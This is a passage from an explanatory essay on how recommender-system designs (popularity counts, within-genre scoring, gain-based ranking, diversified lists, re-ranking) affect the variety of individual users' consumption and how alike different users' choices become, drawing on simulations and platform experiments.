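| True quality | Its exact quality | Smaller | Larger |
| Perfect | Both | Larger | Smaller |
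| Consumption | How many users have taken it | Much smaller | About the same |
| SVD (a form of collaborative filtering) | The same count, with similar users counting for more | Much smaller | About the same |
| Hybrid | Both counts | Much smaller | About the same |

The true-quality recommender is the closest to the one in the 2019 model, and it has the same two effects. Perfect information, however, narrows the range of what people choose in this simulation, whereas it widened that range in the 2019 model. This is probably because users without help settle in a familiar area in the 2019 model but wander in this simulation, where they misjudge genres. Exact information corrects those mistakes and so removes the variety they produced.

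The three recommenders that learn from past choices are the most realistic, and they made users more alike. The variety of individual consumption held steady on average, but it fell for users near the middle and rose for niche users, because the recommenders pushed both groups towards the same popular items. What niche users consumed moved, on average, a long way towards the middle.

A view count can mislead a user with niche tastes. Suppose film A has quality 100 and genre 6, film B has quality 103 and genre 1, and a film's value to a user is its quality minus the distance between its genre and the user's favourite. A user whose favourite genre is 6 gets 100 from A and 98 from B, while a user at 0 gets 94 from A and 102 from B. If most users are near 0, B collects far more views, partly because its quality is higher and partly because it is closer to most people's taste. The niche user can't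 tell how much each reason contributes to the count. If she is unsure about both films, she may choose B because of its count, which raises the count for the next person.

The simulation probably exaggerates this pull because its users all give the count the same weight, while real viewers with unusual tastes can learn that bestsellers disappoint them.

### Popularity within a genre, and a push towards the edges

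Anwar and colleagues then designed two recommenders of their own. One of them compares an item's count only with the counts of other items in its genre:

score = (item's count − average count in its genre) ÷ standard deviation of counts in its genre

Suppose thrillers average 500 views with a standard deviation of 100, and submarine documentaries average 40 with a standard deviation of 20. If each film's score is the number of standard deviations by which its views exceed its genre's average, a thriller with 600 views scores 1 and a submarine documentary with 100 views scores 3, although six times as many people watched the thriller. This correction removes the advantage a genre gets from having many fans, which makes the score a better guide to quality than raw views. Fleder and Hosanagar's discounted filter made a similar correction for each product's total sales.

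This recommender had the same effects as one based on true quality. Each user's consumption became much more varied, but different users' averages moved closer together because everyone took the popular items of every genre. Its users were about as well off as users of the recommenders based on past consumption. Compared with having no recommendations, they got items of much higher quality that suited their tastes less well. A designer who replaces a raw count with this score therefore gives people a wider range without lowering their utility, but does not make them less alike.

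Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Full-stage Diversified Recommendation*, tested a related idea in experiments on over ten million users of a short-video platform with more than 100 million daily users. One change moved a video up the ranking when the system predicted that it would get much better feedback than the average video in its category. These predictions are personal, so the method should align people less than a shared count does. Li and colleagues report improvements in most of their measures of interaction, variety of recommendations and time spent, the largest being 4.645%. This correction for category was one of the two methods that worked best. None of the measures compares users with one another.

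The other recommender that Anwar and colleagues designed favours items far from the middle of the line:

score = user's own estimate of the item's quality × |g|^δ

The recommender suggests the quarter of items with the highest scores. The exponent δ (delta) sets how strongly it pushes towards the edges, and the reported results use δ = 1. Users near the middle took more niche items, but from both sides of the line, so the range of their choices grew while the average hardly moved. Niche users stayed close to their own tastes. Both kinds of diversity rose compared with no recommendation, so a recommender can avoid the trade-off, at least in this simulation.

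Avoiding it left users only about as well off as they were with no recommendations, and the items they took were of much lower quality than those they found with the help of past consumption. The formula may explain why. Estimates of quality vary by a few points around 100, but one item can easily be five times as far from the middle as another. An item with an estimated quality of 97 at a distance of 5 scores 485, while one with an estimated quality of 103 at a distance of 1 scores 103. As published, then, the score reflects distance far more than quality. When δ was high enough, users began to ignore the recommendations. Users in the simulation get no benefit from variety itself, so people who enjoy variety would lose less.

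Users' averages can move further apart without the users sharing fewer titles. The recommender selects roughly the same quarter of the catalogue for everyone, about 130 items by the last round, and users near the middle could share more of those items than they would have without it. Anwar and colleagues measured distances between genres and did not count shared items.

Both designs exist only in simulations where the supply of new items does not respond to demand. On a real platform, promoting niche items would also change what people find worth making. Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, in *The Impact of Recommender Systems on Content Consumption and Production*, point out that research has focused on consumption and studied this effect on producers much less.

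### Counting only what a recommendation adds

Designers usually judge a recommender by how accurately it predicts ratings. Aridor and colleagues propose judging each recommendation by how much better off it makes the user than she would have been without it. Someone who has just enjoyed *John Wick* will probably enjoy the sequel, so an accurate system recommends it. But she can work that out for herself and may watch it anyway, in which case the recommendation hasn't helped her.

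Suppose she has time for two films this week and the system can recommend one. On her own she would choose the sequel, worth 4.5 to her, and another thriller, worth 3. She has overlooked a family drama worth 4. If the system recommends the sequel, she watches the same two films, worth 7.5 in total. If it recommends the drama and she believes it, she watches the sequel and the drama, worth 8.5. Ranking films by gain rather than predicted rating would therefore lead the system to recommend the drama.

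In this example the new ranking widens her range, but it could also increase the overlap between people's choices. In the earlier example, Ann and Ben each chose two neighbouring items until they learned from a recommender that items 0 and 2 were good for everyone. Ann already planned to take item 0, and Ben item 2. A system that recommends one item to each, ranked by gain, would recommend item 2 to Ann and item 0 to Ben, and both would end up with items 0 and 2. If a system estimates common value well and private taste badly, ranking by gain could therefore make people more alike even when their recommendations have nothing in common. Aridor and colleagues did not simulate a recommender that ranks in this way, so its effect on either kind of diversity is unknown.

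The main difficulty is that platforms rarely collect the necessary data. Aridor and colleagues list three kinds: what a user expects from items she has not tried, how those expectations change after she tries something similar, and how much she dislikes risk. The later MovieLens experiment by Aridor and colleagues shows that people will answer questions about their expectations, although members of a research site may be unusually willing.

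A platform could avoid surveys by withholding a recommendation from a random group of users and counting how many of them watch the title anyway. This shows how many extra viewings the recommendation causes, but not whether the extra viewers gave up something better.

### Lists made varied on purpose

The most direct thing designers can do is put more variety into each person's list. In *The Impact of a More Diversified Recommender System on Digital Platforms*, the marketing researcher Guangying Chen and co-authors (2025) tested this with a leading global music-streaming service, randomly assigning users to its standard algorithm or to a version that recommended more diverse content.

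Across all users, the more diverse recommendations did not make listening more diverse, and they slightly reduced the number of days on which people clicked on anything. But among active users, who account for most of the listening, the diversity of listening rose by 0.55% for every 1% increase in the diversity of recommendations, and they listened as much as before. As their listening became more diverse, predictions of what they liked also became more accurate, possibly because a system learns more about people from their reactions to varied suggestions. Guangying Chen and co-authors advise the service to diversify recommendations for active users only.

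This is the best evidence that a designer can widen real people's consumption without losing engagement, although the result holds for only some users. The experiment's abstract doesn't report overlap between users, which could rise or fall. If the added variety comes from the most popular artists in each genre, people will have more artists in common, as simulated users did when Anwar and colleagues ranked items within genres. If it comes from artists with small audiences, they will probably have fewer in common.

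Li and colleagues found that the short-video platform had room for more variety. They divided videos into more than 300 categories and looked at what about 66,000 users saw in a month. Most users saw about 70% or more of the categories they saw that month in a single week. One remedy they tested occasionally lowered the ranking of a category that a user watched a lot and raised one that a separate model predicted the user would watch next. This exploration worked less well than correcting for category or ranking videos for variety as well as relevance.

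### Mitigation when people favour what they already like

Varied lists may not help much if people reject whatever is unfamiliar. Tang, Huang and Sang (2025), in *When Algorithms Mirror Minds*, simulate this tendency, known as confirmation bias. The match s between a user and an item runs from −1 to 1, and the chance that the user reacts positively is

(1 + s)^b ÷ ((1 + s)^b + (1 − s)^b)

where b is the strength of the bias. For an item with a match of 0.5, the chance is 75% when b is 1 and over 99% when b is 5. After each list of 20 items, the system updates its profile of the user, moving it towards the categories she liked and away from those she disliked. It then draws the next list mostly from items that fit the new profile, and can also take her friends' profiles into account. The researchers started the simulation from real ratings on two consumer-review sites, Ciao (7,375 users) and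 Epinions (22,164 users).

They tried four changes to the system. One of them, re-ranking, builds the list an item at a time and always adds the item with the highest value of

0.499 × match with the user − 0.501 × similarity to the items already on the list

Suppose a user's match is 0.9 for thrillers and 0.4 for dramas, and the list already contains one thriller. Another thriller would score about −0.05 and a drama 0.20, so the drama comes next.

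The table gives the change from the unmodified system, averaged over 1,000 rounds, with Ciao first and Epinions second.

| Change to the system | Variety of lists (entropy) | Accuracy | Similarity to the most similar users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose more randomly for users with narrow interests | +6.6%, +6.7% | −2.4%, −3.7% | −0.4%, −0.3% |
| Give dislikes slightly more weight than likes | +5.7%, +6.4% | −2.1%, −2.7% | −0.4%, −0.6% |
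| Re-rank each list for variety | +15.5%, +7.4% | −0.6%, +3.3% | 0.0%, 0.0% |
| Give friends with extreme interests less influence | +5.5%, +11.8% | −7.9%, −4.9% | −1.0%, −1.0% |

Re-ranking barely reduced accuracy on Ciao and improved it on Epinions. Accuracy here is the share of a list that closely matches the system's own profile of the user, so it doesn't measure whether she would have enjoyed the items.

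All four changes made lists more varied, but users stayed almost as similar as before to the people most like them. Re-ranking increased variety the most on Ciao but had no effect on similarity there. We should expect this, because adding genres to everyone's list does not make the lists differ from one another.

Reducing the influence of friends with extreme interests had a larger effect on another measure, the distance between friends' profiles, which increased by 6.5% on Ciao and 31% on Epinions. It also reduced accuracy the most on both sites. Tang and colleagues conclude that their strategies alleviate homogenisation, which is fair for friends' profiles but overstates the similarity results. All these measures compare profiles, which are mixes of categories, and none counts the items that users have in common.

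Their simulation also suggests that the strength of personalisation matters. As the system chose items less randomly and more by how well they matched the user, lists steadily became less varied. Users first became more similar to those most like them, as moderate personalisation gathered them around a few dominant interests, and then less similar, as strong personalisation scattered them again. A designer could therefore make users less alike by personalising more, but their lists would be narrower. The same trade-off appeared in Spotify's podcast experiment when personalised suggestions replaced a popularity list. Tang and colleagues leave testing their strategies on real systems to future work.

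### Why an engagement test can miss convergence

Platforms usually test a new recommender by randomly assigning users to the old or new version and comparing the two groups' averages on a per-user measure, such as hours watched or titles played. These measures don't capture how similar users' choices are, because similarity can't be calculated from one user's record alone.

If the four people in the ring example moved from arrangement C to arrangement B, every number calculated separately for each user would stay the same, but the mean Jaccard index would rise from 0 to 1.

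Users' tastes can also become more alike without changing the average. If two niche users have average genres of −6 and +6 and a recommender pulls them to −2 and +2, their average is still 0. To detect this, the analyst would have to compare how spread out users are in each group instead of the groups' means.

A company that optimises engagement has little reason to check how alike its users' choices are. It does have a reason to track variety within each person's consumption, since Anderson and colleagues found that Spotify subscribers with broad tastes were less likely to leave. Tech Policy Press' *What is media diversity and do recommender systems have it* lists reasons that platforms give for diversifying. Spotify wants to "help users discover new content or inculcate new tastes", and TikTok wants to avoid long runs of similar videos about subjects such as extreme dieting. Those goals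 concern one person's feed. Spotify also wants to spread listening across more artists, which would reduce overlap between listeners if people kept listening to the same number of artists, but that goal concerns artists' audiences rather than how alike listeners are.

Measuring overlap would take very little work, because an analyst can calculate the average number of titles that two viewers share by counting each title's viewers under each version of the recommender. The reported results of the Netflix experiment already include the concentration of plays in each group, so most of that calculation is done.

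A small test can still underestimate the effect of a full launch. Suppose 1% of users get a version that gives popular titles more prominence, and both versions learn from everyone's choices. The extra plays from that 1% hardly change the popularity data, so the test barely starts the feedback loop that a full launch would cause. Training each version only on its own group's choices would start the loop, but a system trained on 1% of the data would predict private taste badly, which could itself make people's choices more alike. Assigning each country to one version would avoid both problems, but a platform has far fewer countries than users to compare.
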